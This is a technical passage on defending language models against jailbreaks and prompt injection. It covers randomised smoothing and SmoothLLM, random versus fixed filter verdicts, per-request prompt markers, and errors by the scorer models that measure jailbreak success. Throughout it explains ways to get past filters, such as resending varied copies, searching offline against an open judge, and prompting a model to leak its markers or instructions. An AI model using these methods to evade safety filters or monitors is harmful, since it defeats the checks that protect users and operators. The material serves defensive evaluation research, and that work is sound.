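Voting over repeated runs doesn't help with a deterministic model, because every run gives the same verdict. Randomised smoothing avoids this by changing the input slightly before each run. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a version for image classifiers with a mathematical guarantee.

Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to the pixels of each copy, classifies every copy, and returns the most common label. A small change made by an attacker has little effect compared with the much larger random noise. If the classifier gives a label to noisy copies with probability at least p, where p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's label cannot change as long as the attacker's change to the image is smaller than

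R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. A radius of 1 covers changing one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or changing a thousand values by about 3% of that range each.

This guarantee, or certificate, holds regardless of how the classifier works or how the attacker chooses the change, so it covers adaptive attacks within the radius. It doesn't cover larger changes or guarantee that the label is correct.

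The guarantee also applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. In practice, Cohen and colleagues estimated p from 100,000 noisy copies per image, accepting a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Predicting only a label, with 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds, but the method abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. One of their classifiers labelled 67% of ImageNet images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

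*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) later attributed the method's measured robustness to combining several copies rather than to randomness.

### From images to prompts

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, applied the idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They had noticed that the strange-looking suffixes produced by GCG often stopped working after a few characters changed. SmoothLLM works as follows:

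1. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. The answering model replies to every copy.
3. A separate check labels each reply as harmful or not.
4. SmoothLLM takes a majority vote and returns one of the replies that agree with the result.

With more than six copies and random character replacements, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on the open model Vicuna, and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. The success rate of PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, fell by only about half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

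The defence needs N replies for each prompt and can make ordinary answers worse, because the model is answering a damaged copy of the prompt. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) found that SmoothLLM worked better when Llama Guard, rather than a simple search for set phrases, checked the replies, but this required running another model.

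#### What the SmoothLLM certificate assumes

SmoothLLM's certificate uses the majority formula, replacing p with the probability that one altered copy stops the attack. To calculate that probability, Robey and colleagues assume the attack is "k-unstable", meaning it fails if at least k characters of its suffix change and works otherwise.

The average prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt replaces 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix on average. If eight changes to the suffix are enough to break the attack, one copy stops it about 78% of the time and a vote over ten copies stops it about 99% of the time. If the attack can survive 16 changes to the suffix, the formula gives the defence zero probability of success, however many copies the vote includes.

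SmoothLLM offers a much weaker kind of guarantee than the image certificate, which covers every change below a certain size. SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only attacks that are fragile in a particular way, so an attacker can look for one that isn't.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that even ordinary GCG attacks don't fit the assumption. As more characters changed, the attacks' success rate on Llama 2 fell gradually and levelled off above zero. They proposed a weaker assumption, in which an attack may still succeed with a small probability ε after k or more changes. In their example, with k = 6 and ε = 5%, ten copies are enough for the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time.

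However, they estimate ε from the average success rate over many attacks, while their formula requires the success probability of a particular attack. As with filter B, an average of 5% could come from a few suffixes that survive every change, and voting wouldn't stop those. The certificate also assumes the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a more general condition. If one altered copy leads to a refusal with probability α, a vote over N copies refuses with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

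α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

This bound is stricter than necessary when N is small, although they call it tight. The table compares it with the exact majority formula for a 95% chance of refusal, counting ties as refusals.

| Copies | α needed according to the bound | α actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 100% | 81% |
| 10 | 89% | 70% |
| 100 | 62% | 58% |

Either way, a large vote helps only if α is above one half. How far the certificate can be trusted against a new attack depends on how strong the evidence is that the attack meets this condition.

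A certificate can also cover an average over inputs instead of each individual input. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines risk as the share of attacks that a judge misses among inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. A limit on that share can be useful for ordinary traffic, but it may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the judge, because adapting changes the distribution.

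#### How smoothing fared in later tests

Random typos do little to disrupt a fluent request whose harmful meaning is spread over the whole text. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore replaced them with changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries. Lin and colleagues combined the two approaches by damaging each copy and then repairing it with a rewrite that preserves its meaning.

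Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested several of these defences on six open models with 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, most of them from public sources. The average attack success rate was 13.3% with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with Semantic Smoothing. With no defence, four of the models refused every prompt, so the averages mainly reflect the other two.

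SmoothLLM lowered attack success on one of those two models, Granite 4.1, from 56% to 49%, which could be chance. On the other, Phi-4, it raised attack success from 24% to 38%. That was the largest increase among 30 combinations of model and defence, so it may be partly chance too. The results give no sign that SmoothLLM protects against this kind of prompt, and only weak evidence that it makes models less safe.

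Pratap and colleagues didn't adapt the prompts to the defences, so a determined attacker might do better. The developers of the defences ran the adaptive tests themselves. Robey and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes against a simplified, differentiable version of SmoothLLM and found that they worked no better than ordinary suffixes. Lin and colleagues also report strong results for their defence against adaptive attacks. Neither result rules out that a better search would succeed, such as one that uses expectation over transformation to find a prompt that works under many random changes at once.

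## Is a defence safer when its verdicts are random or fixed?

Voting reduces the randomness in a defence's verdicts, and an operator can also try to remove it altogether. Lucas and colleagues recommend removing it where possible, arguing that randomness helps attackers who keep trying and adds little protection. Their experiments used image classifiers, and later work disputes the claim that randomness adds little protection.

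### The argument from repeated attempts

In their argument, the attacker keeps sending the same input until the classifier gets it wrong. They call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They assume that attempts take few resources and carry little risk, that one success is enough, and that the defence makes new, independent random choices each time.

As before, a random filter with catch probability c catches N copies of an input in a row with probability cᴺ. A fixed version of the filter makes its random choices once and keeps them, so it catches a given input either every time or never. The chance that it turns out to be a version that catches the input is c, however often the attacker repeats it. Averaged over inputs and over the possible fixed versions, this gives

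average of cᴺ ≤ average of c

where the left side is the random filter and the right side the fixed one. Lucas and colleagues print a stronger inequality, in which the fixed version does at least as well on every single input. That is incorrect. If c = 0.9, the random filter blocks two copies in a row 81% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that the fixed version never blocks that input at all. Their argument needs only the average.

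Random and fixed verdicts are equally safe against a single attempt. Fixing verdicts helps only against repeated attempts, and how much it helps depends on how often the verdicts change. Most of the short-verdict guard models discussed earlier rarely change their verdicts, so they would gain little from fixing them, while gpt-oss-safeguard could gain more.

Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and grouped the results into votes. Randomised smoothing became less accurate as the number of attempts rose, even with 100 copies per vote, which shows that votes of this size still vary on some images. The fixed version used the same noise for every prediction, so its accuracy necessarily stayed the same.

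The assumptions don't fit every attacker. Bans make attempts risky, and a spammer needs thousands of successes.

### How much protection the randomness provides

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether fixed versions are easier to fool with crafted images. They used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes an image slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. For randomised smoothing, the random and fixed versions did equally well once each vote used about five copies. They also did about equally well for a second defence, which adds noise and then adjusts the image to look more like the training data.

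The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. With one fixed noise pattern, the classifier's accuracy under attack, or robust accuracy, was 67%. It rose to 83% with two alternating patterns, and with three it matched the 88% of the original random version.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from cleaning the image. The changing noise accounts for the other 21 points, but that gain may have little to do with unpredictability. An attacker who knew that two patterns alternated could look for an image that fooled the classifier under both. The second pattern may have helped only because the attack wasn't designed for alternating noise.

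Later tests found that such defences gave much less protection without the randomness. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, gave the attacker the random numbers the defences would use. The defences lost most of their robustness, but only when the attacker knew all of the numbers. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

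| Noise and attack | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New noise each time, ordinary attack | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| New noise each time, attack that averages over draws | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Fixed noise that the attacker knows | 23.7% | 29.5% |

The 23.7% is far below the 67% that Lucas and colleagues measured for fixed noise, probably because their attack was weak or their test easier. Their result for the random version, 88%, is also higher than the DiffPure paper's figure of about 71% and the figure of about 46% from two later evaluations that Liu and Wei cite.

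Liu and Wei count only the robustness that remains with fixed noise as genuine. They attribute the rest to randomness that keeps the attack from finding the most effective change. But that is too strict for a defence that really does draw new noise each time. In the earlier notation, where pass(x, r) is 1 if input x gets past the defence under random choices r,

max over x of E[pass(x, r)] ≤ E[max over x of pass(x, r)]

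The left side is the best an attacker can do when choosing x without knowing r, and the right side is the best when r is known. Knowing the noise lets the attacker tailor an image to it rather than find one that works under many kinds of noise. Part of the gap between 59.3% and 23.7% may therefore be a lasting benefit of unpredictability, and part may disappear when someone finds a better attack.

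A different kind of attack, DiffBreak, has already removed the benefit in one case. It makes changes that resemble natural variation in images, and *TARO* (2026) reports that it reduced a version of DiffPure to 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

In many random defences, the randomness does little to stop an attacker from finding an input that works. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, revisited five image defences that earlier researchers had broken by averaging over the random choices. Ordinary attacks that took enough small steps succeeded 96 to 100% of the time without this averaging, because the steps averaged out the noise. Explicit averaging helped only against stronger noise. With the same computation, it raised success against one heavily smoothed classifier from 34.8% to 40.3%.

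Gao and colleagues also found a trade-off between accuracy and protection in defences that randomly change the input. These changes make a model less accurate, so developers usually retrain it on altered inputs. But as the model learns to give the same answer despite the changes, the changes disrupt attacks less. For a defence that combines several random image transformations, retraining brought accuracy back above 90% but raised attack success to nearly 100%. Gao and colleagues proved that the trade-off exists in a simple two-class example. The same reasoning should apply to an LLM judge trained to ignore typos and paraphrases, though they didn't test one.

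### Why a fixed filter can be worse

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) gives a theoretical argument that, for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. Suppose an operator has two filters. One attack always fools the first filter but never the second, another does the reverse, and the attacker knows both. The operator can always use the same filter or toss a coin to choose one for each message.

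| What the attacker does | Fixed filter, known to the attacker | Fixed filter, chosen secretly by coin toss | New coin toss for each message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one attempt | 100% success | 50% | 50% |
| Sends the same attack twice | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Sends each attack once | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Reuses an attack that has just worked, ten times | 10 passes | 10 passes | 5 passes on average |

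The secretly fixed filter is better against exact repeats, as Lucas and colleagues argue, but worse against an attacker who switches attacks or reuses one that worked. In this example, running both filters on every message and blocking any message that either one flags would stop both attacks, but it would take more computation and cause more false alarms.

An input that gets past a fixed filter works every time, for anyone who copies it. One example is the added sentence that got phishing emails past Llama Guard 3. Blocking the exact message may not help much. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) notes that changing a few pixels of a successful attack image usually produces another successful attack. But an operator can reproduce a consistent failure and then check whether a repair works.

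### Does hidden randomness stop a search?

Randomness can also disrupt the search for a bypass. Some attacks use only a classifier's final label and locate its decision boundary by binary search. One wrong label sends the search into the wrong half of the interval. *Closing the Gap* (2023) explains that these attacks assume a deterministic classifier, so random changes to the input are especially effective against them.

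Attackers can get around random verdicts by repeating queries. *PopSkipJump* (2021) describes a label-only search that makes more queries when the labels are noisier. The search worked about equally well at different noise levels, and needed hardly any extra queries when the classifier was nearly deterministic. How much protection the noise gives therefore depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Gao and colleagues likewise conclude that random changes to inputs help mainly against attackers with few queries or little knowledge of the defence.

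A defence can mislead an attacker's search without being random. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) distorts the scores that an image classifier reveals. If the distortion were randomised, each query would return one of two values, and an attacker could repeat the query until both had appeared, which would take only about five times as many queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) similarly points out that averaging cancels random noise but not a fixed distortion. Its fixed distortion held up better than two other defences against adaptive attacks. Both methods protect scores, so they offer little to a service that reveals only whether a message passed.

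*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and random defences against an attacker who had full knowledge of the system and added an optimised suffix to 50 harmful requests. With four fixed defences on three open models, the models refused none of the requests in eleven of the twelve combinations and 2% in the other. With three random defences, including SmoothLLM, they refused 62 to 88%.

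Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that the random defences are safer. They expect that successful suffixes exist and that the attack failed to find them, because the 20-token suffix was long enough to change the apparent meaning of a request. Another experiment shows how easily a search can fail. Against a fixed filter that rejects unnatural text, the attack succeeded 88% of the time when optimised against the whole system, but only 8% when optimised against the answering model alone. Randomness causes a similar mismatch, because the system an attacker optimises against differs a little from the one that checks the final message.

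For one safety detector based on Llama 3 8B, the calculated guarantee for a random defence covered an average of 6.4 replaced tokens in a suffix. Nobody knows how well the defence would hold up against the best possible 20-token suffix.

### What fixing the seed does

Fixing the seed is the obvious way to make a sampled verdict repeatable. *ADS-C* (2026), which alters a classifier's outputs to make the classifier harder to copy, does this by tying its random choices to the input, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. But it also gets the same inputs wrong every time.

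Suppose an LLM judge computes its seed from the text of each message with a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking number. An exact copy gets the same seed and the same verdict, but adding a space produces a new seed. If the judge misses a message under 5% of seeds, an attacker who sends 20 copies with different spacing has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The attacker would have the same chance with 20 exact copies against a judge that picks a random seed each time, but with the hashed seed, a copy that gets through once will pass every time.

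The operator could remove extra spaces before computing the seed, but rewording the message would still change the seed. The hash would also need a secret key. Otherwise, an attacker with a copy of the model could search offline for a wording that gets through and send only that one.

Using a single seed for all messages works better if the judge writes only a verdict token than if it reasons first. A typical program draws a number u between 0 and 1 and blocks the message if u is below the probability of "block". With one seed, u is the same for every message and acts as a threshold. Two versions of a message with block probabilities of 95% and 94% then nearly always get the same verdict. However, a seed that gives u = 0.97 would let both through, along with every other message whose block probability is below 97%, so the operator would do better to choose the threshold deliberately. A judge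 that reasons first makes many random choices, and one extra space in the message can change the whole chain of reasoning, so a single seed does little to stop variants from getting through.

Fixed settings don't guarantee identical results either, because other users' traffic can still change the rounding.

Fixing the seed can also invalidate a defence's mathematical guarantee. Lucas and colleagues point out that the certificate for randomised smoothing no longer holds if the attacker knows the noise, because an attack then has to work only against that noise. Their attack gained almost nothing from knowing the noise when votes used at least five copies.

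*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes a more careful way to remove randomness. The operator draws several seeds in advance, runs the classifier with each one, and takes a majority vote. The fixed vote will probably perform about as well as the random original if the number of seeds grows with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. An attacker who can choose any 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁰⁰ options, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 230. The guarantee could therefore require hundreds of runs per message.

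### Prompts that change with every request

Some developers randomise the prompt instead of the verdict. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for agents that process untrusted text. The agent's prompt places the text between two markers and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. An attacker who knows the closing marker could include it in the text, so that whatever follows looks like a genuine instruction. The method therefore picks a new pair of markers from a list for every request. Unlike a filter, it doesn't block anything, but it relies on randomness in the same way.

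If the list has n pairs, and an attack with the wrong marker still works with average probability b, one attempt succeeds with probability

1/n + (n − 1)/n · b

With 100 pairs and b = 5%, an attempt has a 5.95% chance of success. A longer list of pairs makes a correct guess less likely but can't bring the chance of success below b. If attempts were independent and each had that 5.95% chance, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once.

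Wang and colleagues tested 1,200 attacks, taken or adapted from earlier research, five times each. The attack success rate was 1.8% on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3 70B. These main results don't include a defence that uses the same good pair of markers every time, so they don't show how much the randomness contributed. Wang and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

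In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) replaced the list of markers with new ones generated for each request, so that a leaked marker would be useless later. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attack that combined disguised spelling with urgent language succeeded 88% of the time with the list and 38% with the new markers. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 45% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

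Unpredictability probably doesn't explain the large drop on Llama, because the attack was a fixed text that never adapted to the markers, and no markers leaked during these runs. The new markers also looked different from the old ones, which may have made the boundary clearer to the model. A test that used one marker of the new design for every request would separate the two explanations.

Random markers also can't stop attacks that don't depend on guessing them. In the same study, a message asking the model to repeat its markers succeeded every time with both methods. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) adds that a model may still reveal its instructions if someone asks it to reformat or encode them.

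Neither study of random markers shows how well they work against an attacker who adapts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested setups against adaptive attacks, and only a fixed check in ordinary program code withstood them. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret they had been given.

### When each choice makes sense

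Fixed verdicts help most when people can only resend the same input, such as by pressing a retry button or uploading a file they can't alter. They help much less when attackers can write variants, especially if a trivial change can get a new verdict. Against variants, a filter that compares a stable score with a threshold is a better choice than a sampled judge with a fixed seed, because small changes to a message usually change its score only slightly.

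The answer also depends on whether the harm grows with each message that gets through. Suppose a filter passes each harmful message with probability 5%, and an attacker can send 1,000 messages. If the verdict is drawn anew each time, about 50 will pass. If verdicts are fixed, an attacker who tries unrelated messages will find one that passes after about 20 attempts, and can then send it roughly 980 more times. The random filter is therefore much better when every message adds harm, as with spam or phishing. If one success does all the damage, both filters will almost certainly fail against this attacker, and only the fixed one offers much protection against someone who keeps resending a single message.

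Fixed verdicts are riskier when the attacker can copy the whole defence, such as an open model with a published prompt and a known seed. The attacker can then test any number of messages offline and send only one that is sure to pass. If the service draws new randomness for each message, the attacker can still search offline, but has to find a message that passes under most draws.

An operator could also combine the two approaches by keeping the seed secret and changing it every day. Exact repeats would then get only one new draw a day, and a bypass that depended on a lucky seed would usually stop working when the seed changed. But if each draw had a 5% chance of letting a message through, an attacker who sent the same message once a day for 30 days would still succeed at least once 79% of the time.

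## How much of a measured bypass rate is error by the model that scores it?

A service can record directly whether a filter blocked a message, but whether a reply that got through was harmful is harder to establish. Researchers with thousands of replies usually use another model, the scorer, to decide. The scorer's mistakes become part of the measured bypass rate, and false successes, where it marks a harmless reply as harmful, matter more as the number of attempts grows.

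### How false successes build up

Suppose an attack never works, but the scorer wrongly marks one harmless reply in a thousand as harmful. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is 1 − 0.999ᴺ. For 1,000 attempts that is about 63%, which a study could report as the attack's ASR@1000. The table shows this chance at other error rates.

| Share of harmless replies that the scorer flags | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
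|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99.9% | almost exactly 100% |

Random misses have less effect with many attempts. If a scorer misses a quarter of real successes and an attack succeeds five times on one request, the scorer will miss all five only 0.1% of the time.

False successes build up more slowly if they all come from a few requests, for the same reason that repeated attempts don't help the attacker against filter B. A scorer that misclassified only the replies to one request in a thousand, even if it misclassified all of them, would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the success rate, however many attempts the attacker made.

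Best-of-N is especially exposed to these errors because it generates many replies and keeps the one a scorer rates most harmful. If 10 of 10,000 replies to a request are harmful, a scorer that flags 90% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones will flag 9 harmful replies and about 100 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, is then only 8%. For an attack that gets a harmful reply half the time, the same scorer's precision would be 99%. Comparing attacks with one scorer can therefore favour those that make many weak attempts.

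### People check the flagged replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with human labels. The study used 100 random requests from HarmBench to attack four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen 3 32B. The five attacks were GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts per request, direct prompting (sending the plain request and sampling several replies), and GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a scorer's verdicts to improve its suffix.

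A scorer called StrongREJECT rated every reply from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those it rated above 0.5. They used a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful. A reply could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't have worked, as long as it was an attempt to comply, so strict labelling is unlikely to explain the false successes they found.

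The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid outside workers to label 4,272. The total is 6,642, as the abstract states, so the 6,442 in the paper's introduction is an error. People judged 1,437 of the replies harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%), but the paper swaps these percentages. StrongREJECT was therefore wrong about nearly four in five of the labelled replies, though this average depends on how many replies came from each attack.

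Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other scorers on the labelled replies: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. To compare attacks and models, they used 2,746 replies, half of them harmful for each combination of attack and model, so guessing would be right half the time. On replies to direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. The four scorers' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. Replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to score.

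A better threshold would not have helped much. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored a random harmful reply higher than a random harmless one 64% of the time for GCG and 48% of the time for GCG-REINFORCE. Guessing would give 50%.

These near-chance results apply only to replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which excludes most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. If StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 10,000 replies, another scorer could get the other 9,000 right, guess on the flagged ones, and still be 95% accurate overall. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that the same HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate on 596 human-labelled replies that were not filtered this way.

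The study has labels only for replies that StrongREJECT flagged as successes, so it can be used to estimate how many of those are false, but not how many real successes StrongREJECT missed.

The false successes changed the ranking of the attacks. In the comparison the paper highlights, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction. The corrected rates appear only in charts, so the exact size of the drop is hard to state. The study didn't test models with added defences, but Schwinn and colleagues suggest that Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to produce meaningless text when it encounters unsafe content, could make scoring even less accurate.

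### What multiplying by precision leaves out

Their correction multiplies the measured success rate by the scorer's precision. If an attack appears to succeed on 60% of requests and half of the flagged replies are harmful, the corrected rate is 60% × 0.5 = 30%. This works if each apparently successful request has one flagged reply, as it does when an attack stops at its first apparent success.

An attack that keeps going may get several flagged replies to the same request. If there are m of them, each is truly harmful with probability q, and the scorer's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is real is

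1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

| Flagged replies to one request | Chance that at least one is real, q = 0.5 | Chance that at least one is real, q = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 22% |
| 2 | 75% | 39% |
| 5 | 97% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 92% |

In the example, if every apparently successful request had five flagged replies, the corrected rate would be 58% instead of 30%. Schwinn and colleagues also plot this kind of probability and recommend collecting several flagged replies per request.

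The errors are probably not independent, though, because a scorer that misclassifies one reply to a request may misclassify similar replies in the same way. In the extreme case, the flagged replies to each request are either all false or all real, with half the requests in each group. The corrected rate then stays at 30% however many flagged replies there are, so the true rate in this example should lie between 30% and 58%. Overcorrection could therefore explain part of Best-of-N's fall from first place to last, if its requests had many flagged replies each.

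The average can also mislead when one request produces most of the false successes. If one request produces 500 false successes and 50 others produce one real success each, precision over all the replies is 9%, even though the attack worked on 50 of the 51 requests. Calculating precision for each request and then averaging gives 98%.

Corrections can also turn out to be small, as they did in the GCG experiments by Beyer and colleagues.

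### Successes that the scorer misses

Multiplying the measured bypass rate by the scorer's precision doesn't account for successful bypasses that the scorer missed. For single replies, the result equals the true rate times the scorer's sensitivity, which is the share of truly harmful replies that it flags, so the correction is exact only if the scorer misses none.

Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general-purpose models acting as scorers. Three human annotators judged 45% of the 596 replies harmful by majority vote. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published precision and sensitivity.

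| Scorer | Precision | Sensitivity | Measured rate | Measured rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 3% |

The correction works well for the classifier but makes the other three results slightly worse. Gao didn't tune the prompt for the general-purpose models, so larger or better-prompted ones may miss far fewer successes. Still, the same replies gave success rates from 3% to 53%, depending only on the scorer. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) notes that automated testing tools use scorers ranging from simple keyword rules to LLM judges, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

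A fuller correction allows for both kinds of error. Let s be the scorer's sensitivity and f the share of harmless replies that it flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation. If the true rate is θ, the measured rate is r = sθ + f(1 − θ), and therefore

θ = (r − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It applies to single replies, so using it on ASR@N would require error rates for whole sets of N attempts. The table at the start of this section shows how quickly the false-success rate grows with N.

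The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives both the false-positive and false-negative rates for one scorer, because its team labelled 600 jailbreak attempts that included both apparent failures and apparent successes. The scorer flagged 2.3% of harmless replies as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At those rates, a measured success rate of 60% corresponds to a true rate of 78%, and a measured 5% to a true 3.6%. The scorer overstates success rates below about 9% and understates higher ones.

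These error rates may not hold for every set of attempts. The scorer missed 33% of real successes in biology and 11.4% in hacking. Most of the labelled attempts also came from a sample balanced between apparent successes and failures, unlike the mix in a typical test.

### Which remedies remove which errors

Like a defence, a scorer can make random or consistent errors, and the remedies differ in which kind they remove.

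| Remedy | Random errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Score each reply several times | Removes most | Removes none |
| Add a scorer of another kind | Removes some | Removes those that the scorers don't share |
| Have people label a sample | Corrects the overall rate | Corrects the overall rate |
| Have people read every flagged reply | Removes false successes but not misses | Removes false successes but not misses |
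| Require several flagged replies per request | Removes most false successes | Removes few |

Repeated scoring removed the random errors in the study by Monteuuis and colleagues, but it can't correct a scorer that consistently misreads a certain style of reply. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), small changes that left a reply just as harmful raised one scorer's miss rate by up to 24 points. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* tested four scorers on four benchmarks and found none reliable on all of them. Even changes in formatting caused failures.

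A scoring model's consistent errors can be large. In one of Gao's tests, adding a sentence of refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful reply made the general-purpose models miss between 39% and 88% of the replies they had correctly flagged without it. The HarmBench classifier missed only 0.4%, but an attack optimised against its weights made it misclassify 21 of 30 replies.

That contrast suggests pairing a specialised classifier with a general-purpose model. Counting a reply as a success only when both flag it removes some false successes but misses more real ones. With the HarmBench classifier and Qwen2.5 7B, the sensitivity of this rule could be no higher than Qwen's 17%.

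Some errors remain even when the second scorer is a much stronger model. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), people identified ten harmful replies that the safety judge Jev had confidently rated harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten, the same one. Among the replies that Jev was unsure about, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of the 9 harmful ones but also flagged 26% of the harmless ones. These samples are small, but they suggest that sending only uncertain cases to a second scorer leaves the confident errors uncorrected.

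Agreement among several scorers also doesn't prove that they are right. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four scorers were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. When three of the scorers misjudged a reply, the fourth usually did too, and one scorer was right in only 17% of the cases where the other three were wrong.

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used three models to rate each reply from 1 to 5, and counted an attack as successful if at least two of them gave it 4 or more. This rule protects against one scorer's mistake but not against a mistake that two of them share. In a pilot of 15 conversations, four attacks succeeded, three of them with the top score from all three scorers. The scorers were also the three models under attack, so each sometimes rated its own replies.

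Human labels can correct the overall rate for both kinds of error, as long as people label some replies the scorer didn't flag. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combined the Rogan–Gladen formula with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in s and f. In one of their examples, the scorer flags 90% of positive cases and 30% of negative ones, and the measured rate is 30%, so the corrected rate is zero. With 200 human labels, their formula gives an interval of about 13 points, and narrowing it to 10 takes roughly 360 labels, although they say that about 200 are enough to get below 10.

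The correction becomes unstable when the scorer is close to guessing, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If s is 0.6 and f is 0.5, an error of one point in the measured rate changes the corrected rate by ten points. An alternative called PPI++ avoids the division. It starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adds

λ × (scorer's rate on all replies − scorer's rate on the labelled sample)

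where λ depends on how useful the scorer is. With a useless scorer, λ can be zero, which leaves the human result unchanged.

Labels from one attack may not be valid for another, since the scoring model's accuracy in the study by Schwinn and colleagues varied with both the attack and the answering model. A fair comparison of two defences therefore needs labelled replies from each. People also make mistakes, and the two annotators in *Jev-as-a-Reward* disagreed on 29 of the 193 replies that both could judge.

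Requiring several flagged replies per request takes less work, but it changes what the test measures. If the scoring model wrongly flags one reply in a thousand at random, then over 1,000 attempts, requiring three flagged replies instead of one cuts the chance of wrongly counting a request as bypassed from 63% to 8%. But the test would also count a request on which the attack really succeeds once per thousand attempts only about 8% of the time, even though an attacker may need just one success.

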